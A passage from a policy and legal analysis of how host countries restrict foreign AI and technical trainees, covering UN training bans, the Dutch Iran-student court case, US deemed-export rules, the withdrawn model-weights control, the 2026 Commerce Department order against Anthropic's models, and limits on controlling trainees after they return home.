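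Congress has passed a narrower nationality rule for workplaces. In 2024 it restricted Chinese citizens from working at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories without a waiver, and Cotton has since sought to extend this to all 17 Energy Department laboratories. This rule is easier to defend than a ban on study because it protects particular places that hold secrets, where admitting the wrong person could do more harm.

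### Training bans made for nuclear weapons

Weapons control had nationality rules for trainees before anyone proposed them for AI. In resolution 1737 of December 2006, the UN Security Council called on states to be vigilant and to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its means of delivering nuclear weapons. States had to decide for themselves which subjects these were and how to identify the students.

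The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran led to the lifting of this provision, but it is now back in force. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and by the end of September the Security Council had adopted nothing to stop it. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2026), an amendment to the Dutch sanctions rules, lists Resolution 1737 among those back in force, and the EU reinstated its own version on 29 September. Russia, China and Iran reject the procedure as invalid, so in practice the provision binds mainly the countries that wanted it restored.

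The Council was stricter with North Korea. In resolution 2270 of March 2016 it "decided" that states must prevent such training of North Koreans, using its wording for binding obligations rather than "call upon". The disciplines it listed were advanced physics, advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences, geospatial navigation, and nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering. Resolution 2321 added materials science and several more branches of engineering later that year.

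AI is not on the list by name, but "related computer sciences" could cover some of it. A thesis that trains a neural network to predict airflow around a re-entry vehicle would be an obvious case, unlike one on recommending films. The rule matters little as a precedent for AI talent, because few North Koreans study abroad and their government selects those who do. Their nationality is therefore fairly good evidence of who will control their skills afterwards, but nationality is much weaker evidence for a Chinese or Iranian student who applied independently.

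The Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, a US law of 2012, requires the government to refuse a visa to an Iranian citizen who wants to study for a career in Iran's energy sector, or in nuclear science or a related field in Iran. Applicants for student visas must also convince the consular officer that they intend to go home, so an Iranian nuclear engineer has to show that he will return to Iran but not work in his field there. Since June 2025 this problem has rarely arisen, because another proclamation has suspended the entry of Iranian nationals, with a few exceptions.

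### The Dutch case

The Netherlands turned resolution 1737 into a ban. From July 2008, Iranian nationals could not enter certain nuclear sites, including the research reactor in Delft and the power station at Borssele, or take specialised courses in listed subjects unless the education minister granted an exemption. The University of Twente went further and for a time refused all students from Iran, arguing that it could not keep them out of open lectures, according to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012).

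A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all Dutch citizens of Iranian origin, took the state to court. Behnam Taebi, a spokesman for the students, told Expatica, a news site for foreigners in the Netherlands, that they objected only to the Dutch interpretation of the UN resolution. In a press release on berthub.eu, they argued that the rule was discriminatory, stigmatising, unnecessary and ineffective.

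The Hague district court agreed in February 2010, holding that the state could carry out the resolution without distinguishing between Iranians and everyone else, so the distinction breached the prohibition of discrimination in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010) cited a broadcaster's report that no other country had such a ban on Iranians.

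The government appealed and also rewrote the rule. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2007* (2010), it dropped the ban on entering sites and promised to refuse an exemption only if it judged the individual's risk unacceptable. The new list of subjects was also narrow. For example, it covered chemistry only where it concerned rocket fuel, and laser physics only as used in nuclear technology. In the explanatory note, the ministry insisted that it was targeting risky individuals and not Iranians as a group. But it also conceded that Iran would not necessarily benefit from the knowledge of people with both nationalities, such as refugees. That concession hurt its case, because it meant the rule burdened people the government itself had little reason to suspect.

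The appeal court upheld the judgment in April 2011. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), the minister said that the ruling protected only the claimants and that he would keep applying the rule to everyone else. The letter also gives the state's two reasons for going to the Supreme Court. The first was that the distinction by nationality came directly from resolution 1737, which names Iranian nationals. The second was that the lower court's statements about how UN resolutions relate to other treaties reached well beyond this case. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties, so the state could argue that a duty from the Security Council outranked a ban on discrimination.

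On 14 December 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against the state. DutchNews reported that the court found the country could comply with the sanctions without separating Iranians from others. The state had called this impossible, but other countries had done it, and the court found the state's argument "unconvincing". Univers (2012), Tilburg University's news outlet, reported that the judgment relied on the discrimination clause of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court also held that Dutch judges could fully review whether national measures respect fundamental rights, even when the measures carry out a UN resolution. Busstra (2014), who worked at the foreign ministry that had lost the case, criticised the court in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference* for following two European courts too readily on this point instead of reasoning it out for itself.

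The Dutch government kept the control but stopped basing it on nationality. Under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wijziging van de Sanctieregeling Iran 2012* (2013), anyone, including a Dutch student from Delft, needed an exemption to study a listed subject above bachelor's level. To keep this tolerable, the ministry cut the list to six items, all at Delft University of Technology, among them reactor physics and a student rocket project.

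The 2026 amendment revives this scheme with a far longer list, which closely follows the UN list for North Korea and includes advanced computer simulation and related computer science. It probably covers some AI research that the earlier Dutch lists did not. A rule for all nationalities may still affect them unequally, because the minister has to judge whether knowledge will reach Iran, and an Iranian passport may well count in that judgement. Refusals may again be few, though. Zijlstra (2012), in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, told parliament that the ministry had so far refused only three exemptions under the Iran rules.

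The ruling gives little help to a Chinese applicant at an American consulate. The Dutch claimants were citizens who already lived in the country and could rely on a European treaty, and the applicant has none of these advantages. But the Dutch court asked whether the state could get the same protection without sorting people by nationality, and that question applies to the AI rules too.

### What a university predicts

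There is a reasonable case for inferring risk from a degree at one of the Seven Sons. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that many of their graduates go on to state-owned defence companies or the military. An engineer from one of these universities is therefore more likely to end up in weapons work than an engineer from an ordinary university, whatever either now intends. Former supervisors and classmates also provide an easy way back into that work. The proclamation also filled a legal gap, because the older visa test covers only unlawful exports. In 2018, the State Department had told senators that it lacked the authority to refuse some Chinese students and researchers it thought risky.

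But the employment pattern describes graduates in general, and only about one in 30 graduates of the 11 universities went straight to the United States for further study in 2019. Those who pay for an American master's may be the least interested in working for a state arms company. The universities are also prestigious, and Zwetsloot and colleagues say nobody knows how much students consider military-civil fusion when they enrol. They take no position on whether the proclamation works, and call for more research on how much risk these students pose.

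The order also mostly affects students who learn less of the knowledge that controls are meant to protect. Zwetsloot and colleagues infer that about three-quarters of the affected students are headed for master's programmes, which mostly teach published methods.

The list misses most people at doctoral level. Only 10 per cent of the Chinese graduates who earned American doctorates in 2017, after a first degree in China, came from the 11 universities. If these graduates were five times as likely as the rest to take their skills into weapons work, they would still make up only about 36 per cent of those who did so. If they were ten times as likely, they would make up about half.

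Officials could lengthen the list. Law and Border quotes a State Department paper as saying that more than 150 Chinese universities have received credentials for classified military research since 2009, and says these include leading ones such as Tsinghua and Peking. But a list that long would come close to covering every good Chinese university, so officials would learn little about an applicant from finding their university on it. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest looking instead at departments and laboratories known to do defence work. This would be more precise, since it could catch a missile group at an unlisted university and clear a linguist at a listed one. But it would require far more knowledge of Chinese research than a consular officer has.

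The connection itself can also be hard to establish. In 2021 the Justice Department dropped visa-fraud charges against five Chinese researchers it had accused of hiding ties to the army. According to Kang, an FBI analysis had raised doubts about whether the visa form's question was clear. But a lawyer who strongly opposes the proclamation writes in Law and Border that he has seen individual security checks catch scientists who had disguised their army affiliations. This supports vetting people individually, at least where the agencies have good records.

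Some supporters of restrictions care less about the university than about coercion. Senator Jim Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, argues that every Chinese student is an agent of the party "whether they like it or not", because Beijing can threaten their family at home. If he is right, a degree from Beihang adds little to the risk, and his argument leads to a nationality ban. Maria Zuber, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Congress in 2025 that she knew of no evidence that such pressure had caused America to lose significant scientific information, and pointed to the high share of Chinese doctoral graduates who stay in the country. Her evidence is stronger against the claim that all Chinese students are agents than against a narrower worry about lawful training, since nobody would report a loss when a graduate goes home and uses what he learned.

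Zuber does accept drawing some conclusions from an applicant's university. She said MIT does not take postdoctoral researchers from the Seven Sons. That rule is more selective than the government's proclamation, which does not distinguish between postdocs and bachelor's graduates from these universities. A postdoc has usually spent years doing research there, often on the university's own projects, while a bachelor's graduate may have done little more than pass an entrance exam at 18 and attend classes.

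## What can be restricted or monitored while a trainee is in the country?

The main control on trainees already in the United States is the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. A company or university may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before releasing the technology to a trainee.

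### How the deemed-export rule works

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013 but still describe the basic scheme, define "technology" narrowly as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The rule also covers a program's source code, which people write and read, but not its object code, which machines run. A licence is normally necessary only if the technology or code is on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items. The list doesn't include general skills such as debugging.

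Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item closely enough to learn the technology from it, or receives the technology in speech or writing. COGR, an association of research universities, reproduces an earlier, broader version of the rule in its *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001). That version also counted the use abroad of know-how a person had acquired in the United States, which the 2024 guidelines do not include.

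The rule does not apply to green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum. For everyone else, BIS uses the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, whom it treats as British. By the same logic, a Chinese engineer who settled in Canada before moving to California would normally count as Canadian, although BIS may look at family, money and employment when someone's status is unclear. Proclamation 10043 has no such provision, so the same engineer could still be refused a student visa as a Chinese national.

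The employer then has to check whether sending the technology to that country would require a licence. A past job at an organisation on the Entity List does not change the answer. In an example from BIS's FAQs, an Indian national who used to work for a listed organisation needs a licence only for technology that is controlled for India. But if he is on sabbatical and still employed by that organisation, he needs one for any technology under BIS's jurisdiction, because sharing technology with him counts as sharing it with the organisation.

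Each application covers one person. It includes a passport, a visa and a full history of study, jobs, publications and military service, with any gaps explained. The employer must also describe exactly what the person will do with the technology. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not enough. Its policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions.

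The standard conditions are fairly light. The trainee certifies in writing that he or she will not pass on the technology without any authorisation the regulations require, and the employer limits access to what the licence covers. Once a year the employer reports any change in the trainee's visa or job. If the trainee has left, the employer reports the reason and the next employer, if known, and BIS closes the file. The government's detailed record of the trainee's work therefore ends when he or she leaves, although it might want to know what the trainee does next.

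Some employers have to consider the rule before the person arrives, because the form for certain work visas requires the petitioning employer to state whether the job will need a deemed-export licence, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*. Student visas involve no petitioning employer, so the statement does not cover people who come on them.

### Why most AI teaching falls outside the rule

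Published information is exempt from the regulations, apart from some encryption software, so a professor may explain any method in the open literature to any student. Ordinary teaching is also exempt. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Export controls and educational information*, the teaching exemption covers catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories, again with an exception for encryption.

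For doctoral students, the most important rule is the US fundamental research exclusion, which places research meant for open publication outside most export controls. Under BIS's definition, the results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The group must intend to publish, but a journal does not have to accept the paper.

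BIS has confirmed that the Entity List's licensing requirements cannot apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research. An American professor can therefore write an open paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, even if a consulate refuses a visa to that colleague's student.

A project can lose the fundamental research exclusion through its contract. Berkeley Lab, a government laboratory in California, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have not accepted a sponsor's veto over publication or limits on the team's citizenship. A sponsor who requires a team of only US citizens as a precaution therefore brings the work under export control.

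The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. Controlled technology given to a group for its research remains controlled under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. If a chip company lends a university its confidential designs, a Chinese student may need a licence to see them, even though the group will publish everything it writes.

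A strict reader could argue that the exclusion does not cover practical know-how, because nobody intends to publish most of what a group learns from failed training runs. In practice this rarely matters, because know-how that isn't about a listed item needs no licence. The BIS FAQs state that no way of disclosing sensitive design know-how is more effective than working side by side, but the rule restricts such contact only where it conveys listed technology.

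The government could add much more AI to the control list. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) argues that this would force universities to cut back their AI research dramatically. Most graduate students in computing are foreign, and Brookings considers separate projects for Americans impractical at most universities. This is a strong argument against a broad definition of controlled AI, but a much weaker one against controlling a few specific items that universities rarely hold, such as the weights of the largest unreleased models.

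### The control on model weights

BIS tried such a control in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. A new list entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model.

BIS reasoned that a foreign programme could reconstruct a model's design but could not produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. But anyone can copy weights with ordinary equipment, and their spread would be hard to stop after a single leak. BIS therefore required a licence to export weights anywhere in the world, which it would refuse by default except for 18 friendly destinations.

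It made a large exception for staff. Companies based in the United States or those 18 destinations did not need a deemed-export licence to show weights to their employees, whatever their nationality. The National Law Review quotes the exemption as covering "permanent regular employees". Under that wording, a Chinese engineer with a permanent job could have worked on the weights freely, while a visiting fellow might have needed a licence. The distinction makes some sense, since a company knows its staff better than its visitors, but the exception left most of the foreign nationals who handle weights outside the licence requirement.

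The control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date the Trump administration told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the rule still remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. A rule published on 19 November 2026 removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

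### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a far stricter control on one company, Anthropic. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to fewer customers.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, says that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter explicitly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

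The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The order also affected any customer with foreign staff. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company could make a deemed export if its internal software passed a foreign employee's request to one of the models. Many university research groups would have had the same problem.

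Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and the administration did not comment publicly on its reasons at the time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that account. By Anthropic's account, the worry was about what users could get the model to do. Nothing suggests that officials were trying to stop foreign engineers from learning how to build one.

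Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows BIS to require a licence where goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

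Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence. It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts.

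Lifting the controls did not settle the matter for other models or companies. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected. The November 2026 rule that removed the weights control mainly restricts computing power for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so it does not stop a Chinese trainee from using a model in an American laboratory. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS again claimed authority over remote use, which Congress has not clearly given it, and added a new power to impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. That power concerns chips and related items, but BIS evidently still finds such letters useful.

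### Vetting inside laboratories

Employers that handle controlled technology usually manage foreign staff through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access the technology and under what safeguards. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-checks. At a university, the plan might require a locked room, a separate code repository and a list of people allowed to use them.

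In most industries, an access log records who opened which file. An AI company should also record prompts and outputs, according to Just Security, because an internal model can produce controlled information on request even if no file contains it. Otherwise, an employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled technology without anyone noticing.

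Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to the access a job requires. For most employees, the employer would check only their immigration status and government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about their foreign ties. Those who could copy the raw weights or switch off safeguards would need something closer to a government security clearance, with repeated checks. This is more sensible than a single rule for all foreigners, who are a large part of the workforce. The article cites CSET's finding that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in America were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023.

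The middle level of vetting borrows the "substantive contacts" test from US arms-export rules, where it applies to foreign organisations that receive American defence technology. The organisation checks employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Nationality alone does not bar an employee from access.

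The test is fairer than a passport check, but perhaps by less than it seems. A Chinese engineer who flies to Chengdu every winter and phones her parents on Sundays has both regular travel and continuing contact. If a company counted those, it would flag almost every recent immigrant from China who keeps in touch with family. A paid post at a Chinese institute is much stronger evidence, and the test can distinguish between people only if the company gives such a post far more weight.

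Employment law makes such checks harder. BIS tells companies that its regulations do not govern hiring, and that companies can get the facts they need from CVs and background checks. But American law forbids discrimination by national origin, so a manager who asks only the Chinese staff about their relatives is taking a legal risk. In California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and offer a copy of the report.

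Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests two remedies. Federal agencies could do the sensitive checks and send companies only a recommendation, which a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 may make possible. Congress could instead override the state rules for a few defined jobs. Either remedy would help companies, but an employee might lose access without learning why or being able to correct a mistake, much as refused ATAS applicants do. A confidential appeal to an official outside the company would reduce that problem.

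Vetting doesn't remove the need for a licence where a job involves listed technology. BIS has exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals. For military technical data, the policy is to deny licences to Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, companies are therefore likely to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but let them use the model for other work.

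### Japan, Australia and Norway

Until May 2022, a Japanese university could share controlled technology without a licence with foreigners who counted as residents under export rules, meaning they had lived in Japan for six months or taken a job with a Japanese employer. It now needs a licence if the resident is under strong foreign influence. This covers people under contract to a foreign government or organisation, people who depend on a foreign government for a large part of their income (the guideline is a quarter), and people who act on a foreign government's instructions.

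The Japanese test applies to Japanese citizens too. A professor in Osaka with a well-paid second post at a Chinese state university could fall under it, while a Chinese student who pays her own way might not. The test addresses the actual concern more directly than a nationality check would, and a university can apply it again when someone's funding changes. But universities rely largely on what people declare, and someone acting on secret instructions is unlikely to declare them.

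Australia moved closer to the American model. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply listed military or dual-use technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The government began enforcing the offences in March 2025. The Act exempts fundamental research and people from 25 friendly countries, and it sets looser rules for Britain and the United States, Australia's partners in the AUKUS defence pact. A Chinese or Indian doctoral student is therefore much more likely to need a permit than a German one on the same project.

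Norway uses the broader idea of knowledge transfer. Teaching, supervision and laboratory access can each require a licence if they convey sensitive knowledge. A specialised directorate, DEKSA, has handled export control since January 2025. Controlling knowledge transfer suits practical know-how better than a rule about designs and documents, because students often acquire know-how through supervision. But a supervisor has to work out in advance which parts of several years of conversation might need a licence. That is manageable for work on a missile component but very difficult for machine learning, where most advice is dual-use.

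None of these designs restricts much ordinary AI teaching. The Japanese and Australian rules both depend on lists of controlled technology, and most machine-learning methods are not on them.

### What the student records contain

The United States also keeps records on foreign students whose work involves no controlled technology. The Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a federal database that universities and exchange sponsors update, holds each person's address, field of study, enrolment and expected end date. For graduates on Optional Practical Training (OPT), it also holds the employer's name and address.

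SEVIS was built to show whether people follow the terms of their visas. A doctoral student who moves from flood detection to vehicle detection is still enrolled in computer science, so her SEVIS entry stays the same. The most informative document is probably the training plan that science graduates and their employers sign for the last two years of OPT. It describes the skills the graduate will learn, but the university keeps it on file, and officials have little reason to read it unless they are investigating someone.

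Until September 2026, most students had no fixed departure date and could stay for "duration of status", meaning as long as they kept up their studies or authorised training. In August 2025, the Department of Homeland Security proposed replacing this with a fixed period that matched the programme but could not exceed four years. Students who needed longer would apply to the government for an extension.

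Ending duration of status gives officials an extra opportunity to examine many doctoral students before they finish, since American doctorates often take about five years. Under the proposal, students applying for an extension would give fingerprints and justify the extra time, for example by citing a research delay. But the review was meant to catch overstaying and fraud, so an officer could learn why the research was delayed without learning what skills the student has gained.

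| Record | What it contains | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| SEVIS | Address, field of study, enrolment and any OPT employer | When study and practical training end, or the person moves to another kind of visa |
| Extension application | Identity checks, reason for delay and new end date | When officials decide, unless the person applies again |
| Deemed-export licence file | Work history, the technology released, and yearly checks on job and visa | When the person leaves the employer or gets a green card |
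| Laboratory access log | Files opened and, in some AI companies, prompts and outputs | When the person loses access |

Agencies can keep existing records after these points, but nobody adds to them. A border record may show that someone flew out of San Francisco, but not where they started work the next month.

### One trainee in three settings

One example is a Chinese citizen in the third year of an American doctorate in computer vision who has no green card and no current tie to a listed organisation.

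A trainee starts in an open university group, training a network to find flooded houses in aerial photographs. The group will publish its methods and has accepted no restrictions, so it needs no licence to teach her. Her supervisor can show her how to clean the images, find a bug in the training loop and test the network on partly hidden roofs. SEVIS lists her as a full-time computer science student. If a company lent the group a controlled sensor design, the group might need a licence, but only to share that design with her.

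Her supervisor then wins a defence grant to find vehicles in infrared images. The sponsor reserves the right to approve publications, so the fundamental research exclusion no longer covers the project. She is not automatically barred, but the university has to work out whether the technology is controlled for China. It can apply for a licence if the technology is dual-use and on the Commerce Control List, but a licence for military technical data will almost certainly be refused. The grant contract may also exclude foreign nationals.

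The university writes a technology control plan that keeps the trainee out of the infrared data, the project's code and its meetings. These restrictions protect the sensor's characteristics and the list of targets quite well. But she still shares an office with the people on the grant, and she learned the general methods they use while working on the flood project, so she keeps nearly all the skills despite losing access to this one application of them.

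After her doctorate, she joins an AI company on OPT, in a team that trains unreleased models. Since the November 2026 rule, the control list has had no entry for model weights, so she doesn't need a licence just because she has access to them. She may need one for other listed technology, such as confidential chip designs. Otherwise, her access depends mainly on the company, which might vet her closely, record her prompts and keep her out of weapons tests. A government letter like the one of 12 June could also suddenly end her access to a model.

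Even then, the trainee's colleagues could probably still explain to her why a training run failed, unless the letter also covered that information. A company can keep her from copying the weights, but if it wants her to do the job, it has little choice but to let her learn how to produce better ones.

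## Can a host country restrict what a trainee does after going home?

A host country loses most of its legal power over trainees when they go home. The United States can still control some American technology abroad, prosecute people who take trade secrets, refuse visas and impose sanctions on employers. But none of these powers lets it bar a Chinese engineer in Wuhan from using ordinary machine-learning skills he lawfully learned in Boston.

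### Whose law applies

A state normally makes law for what happens on its own territory and for what its own nationals do anywhere. A returned trainee is usually neither on the host's territory nor one of its nationals. One exception in international law lets a state punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as forging its currency or spying on it. Congress could try to extend this exception to former students who work on weapons, but other governments would probably reject it. China could also claim the same right over Americans who had studied in Beijing.

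Enforcing a law abroad is harder than passing one. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American agents therefore cannot arrest or question someone in China without China's permission, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. American courts generally won't start a criminal trial without the defendant, although a Dutch court tried the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in his absence. Prosecutors usually have to wait for the suspect to travel. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and sent him to the United States, where a jury convicted him of trying to steal aviation secrets.

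American courts also assume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, as it has for export controls and trade secrets.

### When American export rules apply abroad

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American technology that is subject to the export rules stays subject to them anywhere in the world. Sending it from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, and so does revealing it to a national of a third country. Changing its user or use within the same country counts as an in-country transfer. Suppose an American company has a licence to give a confidential sensor design to a civilian mapping firm in Shenzhen. An engineer there who passes it to a missile laboratory may need a further licence, even if the design stays in China.

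Foreign technology that contains controlled American technology is normally subject to American export controls if the American part makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries, and for some sensitive technology any controlled American content is enough.

The abandoned control on model weights would have gone further. It would have covered weights trained outside the United States in a data centre full of controlled chips, and any later fine-tuned version of them. Because the control was based on the chips, a team trained entirely at Tsinghua would have needed the same licence as a team trained at Stanford.

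These rules do not cover most of what trainees learn, because they exclude open research and university teaching. A trainee who goes home with only knowledge from those sources has nothing that counts as a re-export. In a set of questions and answers in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a professor would probably not need a licence to tell a visiting Chinese expert on ceramics about unpublished university research. But it advised the professor to assume that the visitor "will be debriefed later" about anything of military value. The government evidently understood that lawful academic exchange could help a foreign military, but left it unrestricted.

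The academic exemption does not apply to a company's own training courses, so a fellow at an AI company who takes a course covering listed technology has less protection than a student.

BIS could extend the re-export rules to more AI technology by listing it. According to Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to consider how far foreign countries have developed an emerging technology, how a control would affect American development of it, and whether the control would limit its spread. She concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why the government has imposed only narrow ones. The same considerations weigh against controlling practical know-how. Chinese companies already have a great deal of it, as the many DeepSeek researchers with no foreign training show.

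Enforcement is difficult even for technology that is clearly on the list. BIS may investigate abroad, but its officials are supposed to follow the other country's laws as far as possible, and in China they need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a buyer's premises. Inspectors can check whether a machine is where the buyer promised to keep it, but they have no similar way to check what an engineer remembers. Remote access is easier to police. A former employee who opens controlled files from Shanghai with an old password is legally responsible for that release, and the company's logs may record it.

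### The old rule on experience

Until 2016, American export law seemed to cover experience as well. Under the July 2012 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), people could "release" technology by using in another country the "personal knowledge or technical experience" they had gained in America. Read literally, this definition covers almost every trainee who goes home and gets a job.

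The phrase concerned only how controlled technology could get out, and didn't add anything to the list of what was controlled. A graduate who used published methods in Chengdu was outside the rules in 2012, as he would be now.

BIS also seems to have had someone other than a returning trainee in mind. In one of its official examples, a company wants to send an engineer to a foreign customer to install or repair equipment, with instructions not to teach the customer's staff what he knows. BIS still publishes this example, but the answer now refers to the new definition of release.

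In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (June 2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rewriting the phrase to apply only when "U.S. persons abroad" used their knowledge in a way that revealed technology to foreigners. BIS described this as its long-standing interpretation. If that is right, the phrase had long since stopped applying to a Chinese graduate working in China, if it ever did.

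The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the phrase in its final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect that September. One commenter had asked for simpler wording. BIS concluded that the parts of the definition on inspecting items and on spoken or written exchanges already covered the same conduct, so it removed the phrase as a duplicate. It did not present the change as a concession to universities or as an admission that the old wording had failed.

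It is unclear whether BIS ever enforced the phrase by itself, and no well-known penalty is based on it. A lack of separate enforcement would fit the narrow interpretation, since an American who revealed controlled technology abroad would also have broken the rule on spoken exchanges. In the best-known prosecution over foreign students, against the University of Tennessee professor John Reece Roth, prosecutors used the arms-export rules instead. A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of sharing technical data on military drones with a Chinese and an Iranian student, among other offences, but prosecutors did not charge the students.

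### Promises made before leaving

American export law sometimes requires a promise that lasts after the training ends. A licence exception called TSR, for "technology and software under restriction", lets companies share certain technology without applying for a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technology and software under restriction (TSR)*, the technology must be controlled only for national security reasons, the control list must allow the exception, and the destination must be in a group of countries that excludes China. The recipient must also give a written assurance before receiving the technology.

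The 2012 edition of the rule requires the recipient to promise that, without permission, they will not release the technology to nationals of certain listed countries, or send those countries a product made directly with the technology if the product itself is subject to national security controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2012). The assurance isn't only for foreign companies, since *License Exception*, an archived guide from 2008, lists a letter of assurance as a condition for some deemed exports of computer technology.

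An Indian engineer who signed such a letter at an American chip company would therefore still be bound, after returning to Bangalore, not to show the design to a Chinese colleague. If he broke the promise, BIS could cut him off from American goods and technology even though no American court could reach him, which is a serious threat if his career depends on American equipment. But the promise covers only one body of technology, so he could still use what he learned to design other chips. It also doesn't cover Chinese trainees, who need a licence because they are not eligible for the exception.

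Employers can write wider promises into contracts. AI companies normally require staff and visiting fellows to sign confidentiality agreements that continue after they leave. To enforce one against someone in China, a company has to discover the breach, prove it and win a judgment that a Chinese court will enforce. Arbitration makes the last step easier, because China has joined the New York Convention on enforcing foreign arbitration awards. But the convention lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. A Chinese court might well hold a former employee to a promise to keep a data mixture confidential, but it seems very unlikely to enforce a promise to an American university never to work for the Chinese army.

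Most leading American AI companies cannot stop their staff from joining a competitor, because California law voids most noncompete agreements. It would be odd if those companies could control where a former engineer works after moving to Beijing.

Universities have another reason to be careful about such promises. If a fellow agreed to keep results from foreign militaries, the project could arguably lose the fundamental research exclusion, and other foreign students on it might then need licences. A promise about future jobs would probably avoid this problem because it would not restrict the research, but it would be even harder to enforce than a promise to keep particular information secret.

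### The line between a secret and a skill

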